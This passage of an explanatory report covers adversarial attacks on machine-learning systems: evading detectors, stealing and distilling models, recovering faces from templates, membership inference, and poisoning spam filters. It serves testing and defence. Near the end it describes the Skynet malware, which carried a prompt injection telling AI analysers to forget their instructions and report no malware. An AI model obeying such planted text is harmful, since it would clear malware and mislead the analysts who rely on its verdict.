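But successive frames look alike, so misses probably cluster, as they would with the patches on RAND's Jeep. Suppose half of all walkers pass at an angle where the pattern works well and are missed in 90 per cent of frames, while the rest are missed in 24 per cent. The average miss rate is still 57 per cent, but the chance that a randomly chosen walker is missed in all ten frames is now (0.9¹⁰ + 0.24¹⁰)/2, or about 17 per cent, even if misses are independent within each walk. In the extreme case, where all ten frames of a walk have the same result, the chance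 is 57 per cent.

Alert rules that suppress false alarms also make the attacker's task easier. Many owners would rather not act on a single detection, since it may be a mistake. But if the software needs three detections in ten frames instead of one, the attacker's chance of being missed rises from 0.4 per cent to about 12 per cent, even if the frames are independent.

Testers should count each complete walk past the camera as one trial, with the real alert rule switched on. Frames from the same walk are not independent, so 10,000 frames from 20 walks count as only 20 trials. If the system catches a disguised volunteer on all 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If it does so on 60 out of 60 walks, that limit falls to about 5 per cent.

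### Tyres on Russian bombers

In autumn 2023, satellite pictures showed car tyres laid across the wings of Russian bombers at Engels-2 air base, which Ukrainian drones had attacked repeatedly. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that the tyres were meant to confuse weapons that compare sensor images with stored pictures of a target. At about the same time, Ukraine began using a version of its Neptune missile said to carry an infrared imaging seeker. It already had Storm Shadow missiles, which also use an infrared imaging seeker.

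The article presents remarks by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as confirmation. Moore said that when a plane with tyres on its wings is pictured from above, many "computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane", and she called this a classic unclassified example. Her quoted remarks don't mention Russia or its motives, and she gave no figures. Russia has not explained the practice, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*. Some observers thought the tyres physically protected the planes from drones, and the tyres could have served both to protect the planes and to confuse computer vision.

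There is decent evidence that tyres can confuse image recognition, and Russia plausibly used them for this reason, but nobody has published a measurement of whether they ever saved an aircraft. Infrared seekers detect heat rather than colour, so a test with ordinary photographs wouldn't show whether tyres work against infrared-guided missiles.

Putting tyres on an aircraft's wings requires no computation. If the tyres fool a model, it is probably because the model was trained on pictures of bare aircraft. Models can fail in this way without an enemy. Siva Kumar and Anderson describe an experimental US Air Force system for detecting missiles that seemed to be 90 per cent accurate but was about 25 per cent accurate in the field, because its developers had trained it on missiles seen at one oblique angle.

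Ordinary camouflage is meant to deceive people by blending into the background. Goldstein says object detectors are much better than humans at finding camouflaged people, whereas his sweater is obvious to a human but confuses a machine. But some patches are designed to escape both human eyes and detection software. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes such patches and traces the research from printed cardboard to clothing.

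The remedy depends on this distinction. When tyres fool the model, its owner collects pictures of aircraft with tyres on them and retrains it. Moore warned that this is futile if it takes six months and the enemy puts something else on the wings the next day. She wanted users close to the fighting to be able to label new pictures themselves and have the model retrained. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure would take days to weeks and distributing the software only hours, but noticing the deception could take any length of time.

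Retraining works less well against computed patterns, because it can defeat one particular pattern but the attacker can compute another against the new model. To tell whether a pattern exploits something specific in the model or is just distracting, testers can show it to the detector upside down, as Wu's team did with its poster. The inverted poster performed poorly, which suggests that the original wasn't just distracting. Testers also need a plain control, such as a grey rectangle, to separate the pattern's effect from the effect of covering part of the body. Adding a grey rectangle to pictures of people lowered YOLOv2's detection score from 63.6 to 48.0 out of 100, while the computed pattern lowered it to 10.7.

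### A test plan for the port

Published success rates can't replace an agency's own trials. Zhang and colleagues failed to reproduce some of the attacks they tried and suspected that the original researchers had picked their best examples. At the port, volunteers whose photographs are on a test watch list could walk through the hall in each of the following ways.

| Trial | What the volunteer wears or shows | What it measures |
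|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary clothes, no disguise | How often the cameras miss people anyway |
| Simple covering | Plain glasses, hat, scarf or medical mask | What an attacker gains for almost nothing |
| Control pattern | A computed pattern turned upside down | Whether any loud pattern has the same effect |
| Outsider's pattern | Glasses or make-up computed on public face models | The risk from someone without the agency's model |
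| Insider's pattern | The same, computed on the agency's model with its defences running | The worst case, including an adaptive attacker |
| Presentation attack | A realistic mask, a printed face or a screen | Impersonation at gates, and concealment from watch-list cameras |

The volunteers should differ in age, sex and skin colour, and walk at normal speed, alone and in crowds, in daylight and under the hall's lamps. Testers should record the angle, the width of the face in pixels, the similarity score and whether an alert reached the officer's handset. Scores are useful even when an attack fails. If plain glasses lower a volunteer's score from 0.71 to 0.66, he still triggers an alert at the threshold of 0.64, but his score is only 0.02 above it.

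For presentation attacks, testers should report results for each kind of fake separately. If they try equal numbers of printed photographs and masks, a gate that stops all the photographs and half the masks will score 75 per cent, but an attacker will use a mask. Testers also need to count how often the gate rejects genuine travellers, because a gate that rejects everyone would stop every fake.

The trial that simulates an attacker with inside knowledge is the most expensive, since it requires the model's weights and people who can design an attack around the defences. An agency that can't get the weights could have the supplier run the trial with an outside observer. Skipping it would mean relying on attackers not knowing how the model and its defences work. Where a system uses several sensors, as an aerial surveillance system might, testers should try each deception on every sensor and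 then on the combined output. They should build and photograph the deceptive objects, since a pattern designed in simulation may be impossible to make physically.

### What the defences buy and what they cost

Adversarial training makes a whole class of patterns less effective, not just the one that testers found. It also reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs and requires a lot of computation, as described earlier. When Goldstein wrote, he thought surveillance organisations were unlikely to want such models because they performed so poorly. The protection is also partial. Siva Kumar and Anderson claim that attackers still succeed in roughly half of all attempts against models built with the best robust methods, although they don't give the conditions behind the figure.

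A cheaper measure, which Zhang and colleagues recommend for aerial images, is to analyse each image at several sizes and combine the results. They expect a patch that works at one size to fail at others, but they didn't test this. An adaptive attacker would compute a single pattern for all the sizes, but that pattern would have to be larger or less effective. The method also requires extra computing for every image.

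Combining different sensors gives stronger protection, because one object then has to deceive instruments that work on different principles. How much stronger depends on how the software combines them. Suppose a patterned shirt hides its wearer from an ordinary camera 57 per cent of the time and an infrared camera misses 10 per cent of people, and suppose each camera raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of empty scenes. If errors are independent, the choice of rule gives these results:

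| Alert rule | Wearers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either camera detects a person | 5.7% | about 2% |
| Both cameras must detect a person | 61.3% | 0.01% |

Under the second rule, the two sensors together perform slightly worse against the shirt than the ordinary camera alone. The first rule catches nearly everyone but doubles the false alarms, which somebody has to check. The assumption that the sensors fail independently is again weak. Zhang and colleagues warn that an object that is unusual for one sensor may be unusual for another, and a heavy coat or a layer of tyres could change both the visible and the infrared picture. The owner also has to buy, align and maintain the second sensor. The gain is smaller for face matching, since an infrared or depth camera may reveal a mask or a flat photograph but can't easily identify the person behind it.

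Human review of alerts protects against false matches, because an officer can compare the two pictures and reject a wrong one. A person on the floor may well notice bizarre glasses, but an officer who sees only alerts never sees the travellers the software missed. To find them, someone would have to look at unflagged footage as well. Checking a random sample of that footage is a reasonable way to discover a method in wide use, but it is unlikely to catch one careful traveller. On a day like the Manchester deployment, with 34,400 faces, a 1 per cent sample means inspecting 344 pictures, with only a 1 per cent chance of including one particular evader. If a smuggling network sold the same glasses to 100 people, the chance of catching at least one of them over time would be about 63 per cent, provided the reviewer recognised the glasses as suspicious.

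## Limiting what queries and captured devices reveal

A smuggling network designing glasses to fool the port's face matcher would do much better with a copy of the matcher, because it could try thousands of designs in private and send a traveller through the hall only after finding one that worked. An attacker might steal the weights from a server, but can also build a copy from the model's answers or take one from a captured device. Answers and devices may also reveal whose records an agency holds, and a language model may repeat secrets from its training text.

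### Recovering a simple model from its scores

Model extraction is easiest to follow with logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *β*))

Here *x* is the list of inputs, *w* the list of weights and *β* a constant. Anyone who sees the exact probability can undo the conversion:

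ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *β*

Each query therefore gives one linear equation. A model with 50 inputs has 50 weights and one constant, *β*, so 51 queries are enough to find them all, provided the equations are independent. If the attacker can set every input to zero, the answer is *β* itself. Setting only the first input to 1 gives the first weight plus *β*, and the other weights can be found the same way.

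Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used queries to copy models they had trained in their own accounts on two commercial services. At Amazon, they needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy one logistic model, and 1,485 queries and 149 seconds to copy another. At BigML, they copied two decision trees, which need a different method, with 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All four copies matched the originals on every input tested. The four attacks together would have cost less than $4 at Google's minimum price for model queries at the time, 50 cents per 1,000.

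The services made their models easy to copy by returning scores to many decimal places. When Tramèr and colleagues used only the predicted labels, their copies still agreed with the originals on more than 99 per cent of inputs for several kinds of model, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) describes follow-up work in which researchers inferred a network's design and training settings as well as its weights.

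### Copies of deep networks

A face matcher may have millions of weights spread over many layers, so the equations for recovering them are no longer linear. They also have no single solution, because swapping two internal units along with their connections reorders the weights without changing the matcher's outputs. An attacker therefore usually trains a new network to imitate those outputs.

The copy may be as accurate as the original and still give different answers. Two models that each get 95 per cent of pictures right could disagree on up to 10 per cent of them, if they never fail on the same picture. Tramèr and colleagues measured agreement both on inputs like the training data and on inputs drawn at random from everything the model accepts, because a copy can match the original well on the first and badly on the second.

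How much this matters depends on what the copy is for. A rival company mostly wants accuracy, while someone preparing an evasion attack needs the copy to fail on the same altered pictures as the original, and a fairly rough copy may be enough for that. In RAND's experiment, attacks designed on a substitute model did nearly as much damage as those designed with full knowledge of the target. Researchers also used a copy to get past Proofpoint's email filter.

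Unlike travellers at the port, another customer of the same supplier may see the match scores, and he can submit as many pictures as he likes. If the product also exports templates, he gets several hundred numbers for each picture.

Researchers have recovered some of the weights of large commercial models by querying them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues attacked the last layer of a language model, which converts an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The list is much shorter than the vocabulary, so the scores can vary in only as many independent ways as the list has numbers. By collecting enough scores, the team worked out the length of the list and then the layer's weights, which they recovered exactly up to a change of coordinates. Doing this to two older OpenAI models cost under $20. The attack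 did not reveal the other layers, and OpenAI and Google later restricted the outputs that had made it possible.

### The copying that US laboratories alleged in 2026

The biggest copying campaigns on record, if the allegations are right, used distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The company attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

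The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what each firm gained. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gives another model far more to learn from than the answer alone. Anthropic also claims that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to Anthropic's new model within 24 hours of its release.

Anthropic says it identified the firms from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Its post doesn't include those records, so outsiders can't check much of this, and Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses.

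The US government then made the same accusation in an April memo, in which White House science adviser Michael Kratsios described industrial-scale campaigns based mainly in China. Eadicicco (2026), in *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in 'industrial-scale' campaign*, reports that the administration planned to share information with US companies and look for ways to hold foreign firms accountable. China's foreign ministry called the claims groundless, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*.

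The dispute intensified in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Kratsios said the company had built it by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its gains to the company's own architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for Kratsios's claim (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

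According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. This public evidence is consistent with distillation, but a model could also pick up the name from Claude transcripts on the open web. Huang's denial doesn't settle much either, because a company can invent a better architecture and still train it on the answers of another company's model.

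In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six firms, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named. The agencies say the six have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Some details may be unreliable, since the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first appeared.

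Penalties have come more slowly. The Straits Times reported in *Trump under pressure over China's AI surge amid 'distillation' accusations* that by July, the Commerce Department was investigating Moonshot and other Chinese firms over their use of restricted chips, and the Treasury secretary had threatened sanctions. Microsoft, Meta and other companies asked for a legal and commercial framework instead of broad restrictions. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass a law against model theft. Days later, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concluded that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models and recommended penalizing those responsible.

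Companies and several government bodies have reported large-scale copying, so the evidence that it happened is fairly strong. It is much less clear how much the copying contributed to any one Chinese model. An agency's own model on a closed network has fewer, more easily identified users, so nobody could open 24,000 fake accounts on it. But a contractor with legitimate access to a model, such as one that interprets radar images, could still collect its answers and use them to train a cheaper imitation.

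### Drones and cameras in enemy hands

An army that puts a model in its drones should expect to lose copies of it. The model has to run on a small computer, and Smith and Ingram give Nvidia's Jetson and the Raspberry Pi as examples. To make a model fit, engineers often store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, which can slightly reduce its accuracy. An enemy who recovers a drone gets this 8-bit version, which the other drones also carry.

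Both sides in Ukraine take apart the drones they recover. In 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service reported finding a Jetson Orin module in the V2U, a Russian attack drone that the agency said could search for and select targets by itself. There is no well-documented public case of either side extracting a working model from recovered hardware, although neither would have much reason to announce one.

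Encrypting the stored file doesn't fully protect the model, because the device must decrypt the weights to use them. A side-channel attack infers secrets from physical traces of a computation, such as power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions. In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath and colleagues recovered weights from neural networks running on Jetson devices by measuring the devices' electromagnetic emissions. In *TPUXtract* (2024), Kurian and colleagues identified the layer settings of networks on Google's Edge TPU, another small AI processor, with 99.91 per cent accuracy. Their attack reveals the network's design but not its weights.

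Both teams worked in laboratories with functioning hardware, whereas a crashed drone may be burnt or waterlogged. But an army that recovers fifty drones of the same type needs only one that still runs.

An adversary that captures a detector may not need its weights. If the detector works at 30 frames a second, the adversary can run about 2.6 million queries a day, and the owner can't suspend an account or spot odd queries in the logs. The adversary's engineers can test camouflage nets, paint and decoys on the detector until they find something that fools it.

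### Rebuilding a face from a template

If a stolen camera does its own matching, it contains templates of people on the watch list as well as the model, and the templates may be more sensitive.

A template looks anonymous, but someone who also has the model can search for a picture *x* that produces nearly the same template, by minimizing

‖*T*(*x*) − *t*‖² + *λR*(*x*)

Here *t* is the stored template, *T*(*x*) is the template the model computes from the picture *x*, and *R* penalises pictures that don't look like faces. As in evasion, the search changes the picture and keeps the weights fixed.

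If a face image reconstructed from a stored template matches that template, it can fool the original matcher, but it may still look nothing like the person. To test the likeness, testers can use another company's matcher to compare the image with a different photograph of the same person, and ask people to use the image to pick the person out of several faces. An image that passes only the original matcher might still open an automated gate that uses the same model. If it also passes the other tests, the agency should protect its templates as carefully as the photographs.

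An attacker who already has photographs of possible suspects can run them through the stolen model and compare the results with the stolen templates, much as the port does, without reconstructing anything. This is simpler and probably more dangerous, since a smuggling network knows what its own couriers look like.

Model inversion starts from the trained model instead of a stored template. Smith and Ingram show a face that Fredrikson and colleagues recovered from a face recognition model in 2015, along with clearer reconstructions from 2020. The port's supplier didn't train the model on the watch list, so inverting the model alone wouldn't expose the list.

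Some kinds of model contain training records directly. Tramèr and colleagues found that extracting one of these, a kernel logistic regression model, revealed a good deal about individual training examples.

### Testing for membership

Membership inference usually relies on a model being more confident about records it has trained on. The attacker submits a record and checks whether the model's confidence is unusually high, ideally by comparing it with the confidence of similar models that never trained on that record. If an agency had fine-tuned the model on custody photographs or pictures of its informants, membership would show that a person had dealt with the agency. Learning that a traveller's portrait was among millions of web photographs would be of little use.

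Average accuracy can badly misrepresent this risk. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 are in the training data, with one of two methods:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 60% (60 people) | 5% (5 people) |
| Non-members flagged | 40% (3,960 people) | 0.01% (about 1 person) |
| Average of the two success rates | 60% | about 52.5% |
| Chance that a flagged person is a member | 1.5% | about 83% |

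A hostile service could act on Method B's results, even though the method looks barely better than guessing on average, whereas Method A produces a list of 4,020 names, nearly all of them wrong. Testers should therefore report the share of members correctly identified at a fixed low false-alarm rate, such as 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. This requires a large test set, because even if none of 10,000 non-members triggers a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence.

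The same reasoning applies to face reconstruction. A match between a rebuilt face and its owner means little if the matcher's threshold is so low that one stranger in ten also matches.

A smuggling network can find out whether a courier is on the watch list, as opposed to in the training data, without any statistical analysis. It can send him through the port and see whether officers stop him. The network may lose the courier, but it could use someone expendable to check whether a particular route or false identity had come to the agency's attention.

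### Training a model on classified reports

For most agencies, the supplier is responsible for the training data. That would change under a plan that MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026. According to the passage quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, the Pentagon has discussed secure environments in which companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. Surveillance reports and battlefield assessments "could become embedded into the models themselves".

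The Decoder adds that the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, company staff would need security clearances to see it, and a trial with unclassified data would come first. Permission to run a model on a classified network doesn't imply that a company may also train it there. Models already answer questions about classified material without learning from it, and in May the Pentagon announced deals with Nvidia, Google, SpaceX and others to bring their systems onto classified networks, according to *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026).

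A filing system can check a user's clearance before opening a document. Training a model on thousands of reports spreads their contents across its weights, so nobody can mark certain weights as secret and lock them. Everyone who uses the model queries the same weights, including people who aren't cleared to read some of the reports.

Many secrets are restricted to people who need them for their work, so clearance levels are only part of the problem. An analyst cleared for top-secret material on shipping may have no right to know the name of an informant in a foreign ministry. If the model produced that name in one of every 100,000 answers, and analysts asked 50,000 questions a day, it would reveal the name about once every two days. Many of those analysts wouldn't realise what they had read, but a spy among them could keep asking questions until the name appeared.

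Training the model to refuse such questions would help, but a refusal is learned behaviour, not access control, and users have repeatedly found wordings that get round it. Removing a report after training is also difficult, since the only sure method is to return to a version of the model that had not yet learned the report and retrain without it.

The unclassified trial would be a good time to measure the leakage. Testers could plant invented reports that each contain a random six-digit code, train the model and then check how highly it ranks the right code among the million possible codes. If the model has memorised nothing, the right code should on average rank around the middle. If the right code ranks first, the model has memorised it. Planting some codes once and others ten or a hundred times would show how quickly memorisation increases with repetition. This tests only for exact wording,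 so a model could pass and still reveal the substance of a report by paraphrasing it.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the main defence against this kind of leakage that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. Take two collections of data, *D* and *D′*, that differ by one record. A randomised training method *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

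Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

The parameter *ε* (epsilon) limits how much including a record can change the probability of any result, and a smaller value means more privacy. *δ* (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. Ignoring *δ*, including a record can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely when *ε* is 0.1, 2.7 times as likely when it is 1, and nearly 3,000 times as likely when it is 8.

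This limits membership inference. If *δ* is zero, the share of members an attacker correctly identifies can't exceed e^*ε* times the false-alarm rate. At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the attacker can identify at most 0.27 per cent of members when *ε* is 1, about 2 per cent when it is 3, and nearly all of them when it is 8. Real attacks may identify far fewer members than the limit allows, so a model trained with a large *ε* may still be safer than an ordinary one, but the guarantee is then too weak to prove it.

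Developers usually achieve differential privacy during training by calculating the gradient for each example separately, capping its size and adding random noise before adjusting the weights. This slows training and makes the model less accurate. Accuracy tends to fall most on rare cases, because a few examples can't outweigh the noise. This is a problem for military work, where a new missile launcher may appear in only a handful of pictures.

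The guarantee also applies to individual records, but a fact an agency wants to protect may appear in many of them. For a group of *k* records, *ε* becomes *kε*. If an informant's name appears in 20 reports and *ε* is 1 for each, the factor for all 20 is e²⁰, or about 485 million, which offers no meaningful protection. The agency could treat everything about one informant as a single record, but it would first have to find all of it.

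### Choosing among the defences

| Defence | What it makes harder | Main cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser outputs | Extraction and membership inference | Users can't judge borderline answers | Attacks that need only labels |
| Query limits | Copying through one account | Heavy but legitimate users hit the limit | Many accounts; captured devices |
| Monitoring | Coordinated copying | Staff time, and logs that are themselves sensitive | Slow copying that resembles normal work |
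| Differential privacy | Membership inference and memorising single records | Accuracy, especially on rare cases | Copying the model; facts found in many records |
| Encrypted hardware | Reading weights from a captured device | Money, power and key management | Side channels; queries to a working device |
| Separate models by clearance | Leaks to users without clearance | More training and upkeep | Leaks among users of the same model |

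Making outputs coarser is the easiest first step, but rounding scores gives limited protection. In the logistic model above, an attacker who sees a probability near 0.5 rounded to two decimal places still knows *w*·*x* + *β* to within about 0.02, and can narrow that further with extra queries. Removing scores is better, but even if the attacker then needed a hundred times as many queries as 1,485, they would take only about four hours at the speed of Amazon's service in 2016.

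The officer's handset at the port could show the two pictures without the similarity score, but the officer would then have no warning that a match is marginal. A label such as "borderline" might be a fair compromise, with exact scores logged for testers.

Query limits depend on knowing who is asking. Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per fraudulent account, which many honest customers would exceed. A limit is harder to evade inside an agency, where each account belongs to a named employee.

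Monitoring looks for patterns across many queries. Anthropic describes near-identical prompts arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs from the September advisory, including nonstop use and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits. An operations centre could show both during a crisis, so an agency would need to learn its own normal pattern of use before acting on such signs.

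The same advisory recommends subtly altering the answers given to users suspected of copying a model, and suggests that providers move these users to a weaker model without telling them. This may suit a company selling a chatbot, but it's a bad idea in an intelligence agency. An analyst wrongly flagged for working through the night would unknowingly receive worse answers and might pass them on to a commander. Suspending her account and calling her would be safer.

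Encrypted hardware is worth buying for devices that may be captured, but the owner shouldn't expect it to keep the model secret forever. A device can hold the key in memory that loses its contents when the power fails, but then a brief power cut leaves a friendly drone without its model until somebody reloads the key. Putting less on the device is also sensible. A handheld camera may need only the part of the watch list relevant to that day's operation, and the most sensitive names can stay on a guarded server, though checking them then requires a connection. The owner should also plan to replace the model after a device is lost, and give other units a different model if it can accept the drop in quality that RAND found when it split its training data.

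Training separate models is the most dependable way to keep classified training data from users without clearance, because a model can't reveal a report it wasn't trained on. Training one for each clearance level is feasible. Need-to-know restrictions are much harder to match, since ten restricted programmes allow 1,024 combinations of access and no agency will train that many models. It is more realistic to train each model on material that all its users may read and keep the closely held reports in a searchable document system that checks permission each time. The model would then contain less information about the most sensitive subjects, and its answers would depend on what the search finds.

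## Testing AI that defends computer networks

Someone who writes malware can buy the antivirus product he wants to beat and test new versions of his program on it at home, whereas a traveller at the port gets one walk past a camera and never sees his score. If the product catches 99 per cent of the versions he tries, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 versions gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. He needs to send his victims only that one. In practice, a product that catches one version will often catch similar ones, which lowers his chances, but he also learns from each failure, which raises them.

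Attackers can pay for help evading antivirus software. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview based on his work at Google, describes underground services that test a file against all antivirus software. Other services disguise a malicious document so that antivirus products miss it, and offer a warranty.

### How a detector scores a file or an email

Antivirus software that uses machine learning often classifies a program before it runs, based on a list of features. According to MITRE ATLAS, the features used by Kaspersky's detector include details from the file's header, statistics about its sections and the readable text inside it. A mail filter may score words, links and the sender's reputation, and a traffic monitor may score the web addresses a computer contacts. The model combines the features into a total score, and the software blocks anything above a threshold.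 In the simplest case, as in logistic regression, the total is a weighted sum, with positive weights for features common in malware and negative weights for features common in harmless programs.

Suppose the threshold is 3 and a piece of malware scores 6. If each line of text copied from a popular game lowers the score by 0.5, seven lines bring it down to 2.5 and the file gets through. The malware still works because the computer never executes the added text. Most changes to a program's instructions would break it, but adding unused material usually doesn't.

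A developer can allow no negative weights in the detector, so that adding material to a file never lowers its score. The detector then can't use evidence that a file is harmless, so it will probably raise more false alarms.

### Tests and real attacks

MITRE ATLAS separates exercises, which researchers carry out, from incidents. The table keeps that distinction.

| Target | Date | Who did it | Type | Outcome |
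|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | July 2019 | Skylight Cyber, a security firm | Demonstration | Most of the malware tested got through |
| Proofpoint mail filter | September 2019 | Researchers at Silent Break Security | Demonstration | A copy of the filter helped them get emails past the real one |
| Kaspersky antimalware model | June 2021 | Kaspersky's own researchers | Demonstration | Most of the altered files got through |
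| Gmail spam filter | Late 2017 to early 2018 | Spammers | Real attacks | At least four large attempts, with no published result |
| VirusTotal, a file-sharing and scanning site | 2020 | Unknown | Real incident | Security companies labelled broken files as ransomware |
| Language models that analyse malware | June 2025 | Unknown | Real sample, apparently a prototype | Failed on both models tested |

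Skylight's attack on Cylance worked much like the example above, although Cylance used a neural network rather than a simple sum. The researchers found that the model had a strong bias towards a particular game, and they exploited it by appending a list of strings to malicious files. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes Skylight's finding that the method worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90 per cent of a larger sample of 384.

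Cylance's own tests put the success rate at 50 per cent, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). Even at that rate, an unskilled attacker could expect to succeed after a couple of tries with different programs. Skylight published the flaw on 18 July and Cylance patched it by 21 July. (MITRE ATLAS dates the case to 7 September, which looks like an error.)

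The patch removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering and changed the model to detect features with disproportionate influence. The CERT Coordination Center nevertheless thought attackers could almost certainly still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features. It based this on attacks against image models and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes such attacks harder. Kaspersky's test two years later provided some evidence. Its researchers worked out which features the software collected on a user's computer, trained a substitute model on files that the software had labelled, and altered malware to evade the substitute. Most of the altered malware also evaded the real model.

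Proofpoint's email filter wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it processed. Researchers sent many emails through the system, collected the scores and trained a copy of the filter, which showed them how to write emails that the real one would rate favourably. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the flaw as affecting versions up to 8 September 2019. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), a Spanish listing of the same flaw, rates it 3.7 out of 10, or "low". That rating may be fair for the flaw by itself, since getting an email delivered doesn't give an attacker access to a system, but a phisher who has copied the filter can use the copy to improve every later email.

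### The simple methods criminals use

The Gmail cases come from Bursztein. One spammer noticed that when an email contained the same multipart attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last. He put the names of many reputable websites into the first part, where the filter would scan them but the recipient wouldn't see them. The trick used the same idea as the Cylance bypass and needed no computed pattern.

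Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that this is typical. Their evidence includes screenshots of 100 phishing pages that evaded a commercial detector. Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* advertises a talk in which two members of the team presented 11 tactics that phishers use. The methods can be very basic. If a detector looks for a bank's logo, a phisher imitating the bank may get past it by leaving the logo out or by loading the logo after the detector has taken its snapshot of the page.

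All 100 pages had already got through, so they can't show how often such tricks succeed. A screenshot also might not reveal a computed change too faint to see. The collection supports the claim that simple methods are often enough more strongly than the claim that nobody uses sophisticated ones.

Laboratory results can also make a detector look stronger than it is. Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) reviewed common mistakes in tests of phishing detectors that compare a page with known brands, then attacked two leading ones, PhishIntention and Dynaphish. Both were much less robust to attack than the original studies had reported.

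A buyer should test the product the way an attacker would. Testers can start with a harmless program that behaves like malware, alter it until the product lets it through, and check that it still works. The number of attempts they need is more informative than the share of old malware the product catches. If they need only 20, the product offers little protection against an attacker who can buy a copy and practise on it.

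They should also test the layers together. If a mail filter and an antivirus program each miss 10 per cent of attacks, and their misses are independent, only 1 per cent get past both. An attacker who raises the antivirus program's miss rate to 85 per cent gets 8.5 per cent past both, compared with 85 per cent if there were no mail filter. The CERT Coordination Center recommends layers for this reason, including older methods such as fixed rules and signatures of known malware.

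### Malware written for AI analysts

Analysts now use language models to work out what suspicious programs do. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (June 2025) described a malware sample called Skynet that contained a prompt injection, with instructions for any model analyzing it to forget its previous instructions and report that it had found no malware.

The prompt injection failed when Check Point Research tested it on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, which both carried on with their analysis. The malware sample looked unfinished, since it printed the files it collected on the victim's own screen instead of sending them to anyone. An anonymous user in the Netherlands had uploaded it to VirusTotal, and its author's purpose is unknown. The failure of one clumsy attempt against two models is little evidence of how a well-written one would perform. Because some analysis tools also let the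 model run commands on a computer, a successful injection could do more than produce a wrong verdict.

In July 2025, Ukrainian authorities reported LAMEHUG, malware that used a language model to write its commands while it ran. MITRE ATLAS attributes it to APT28, a group backed by the Russian state. The attackers sent it from a compromised government email account to targets in Ukraine's security and defence sector. A detector that looks for known commands inside the file may find none, although the malware doesn't attack the detector's model. MITRE ATLAS gives no measurement of how much this helped the attackers evade detection.

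### Why retraining gives attackers a way in

A detector trained last year may miss this year's malware, so security companies keep retraining their detectors on new files and users' reports. Anyone who can submit files or reports can therefore add to the training data.

Gmail users can mark an email as "not spam", and Bursztein says that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly do this to huge numbers of their own emails. He describes four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but doesn't say whether any of them changed what the filter let through. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1 per cent of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a much smaller filter, useless, and that a more focused attack could stop a victim from receiving a particular email. Blocking one message at the right moment could harm a military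 headquarters more than letting in a thousand advertisements.

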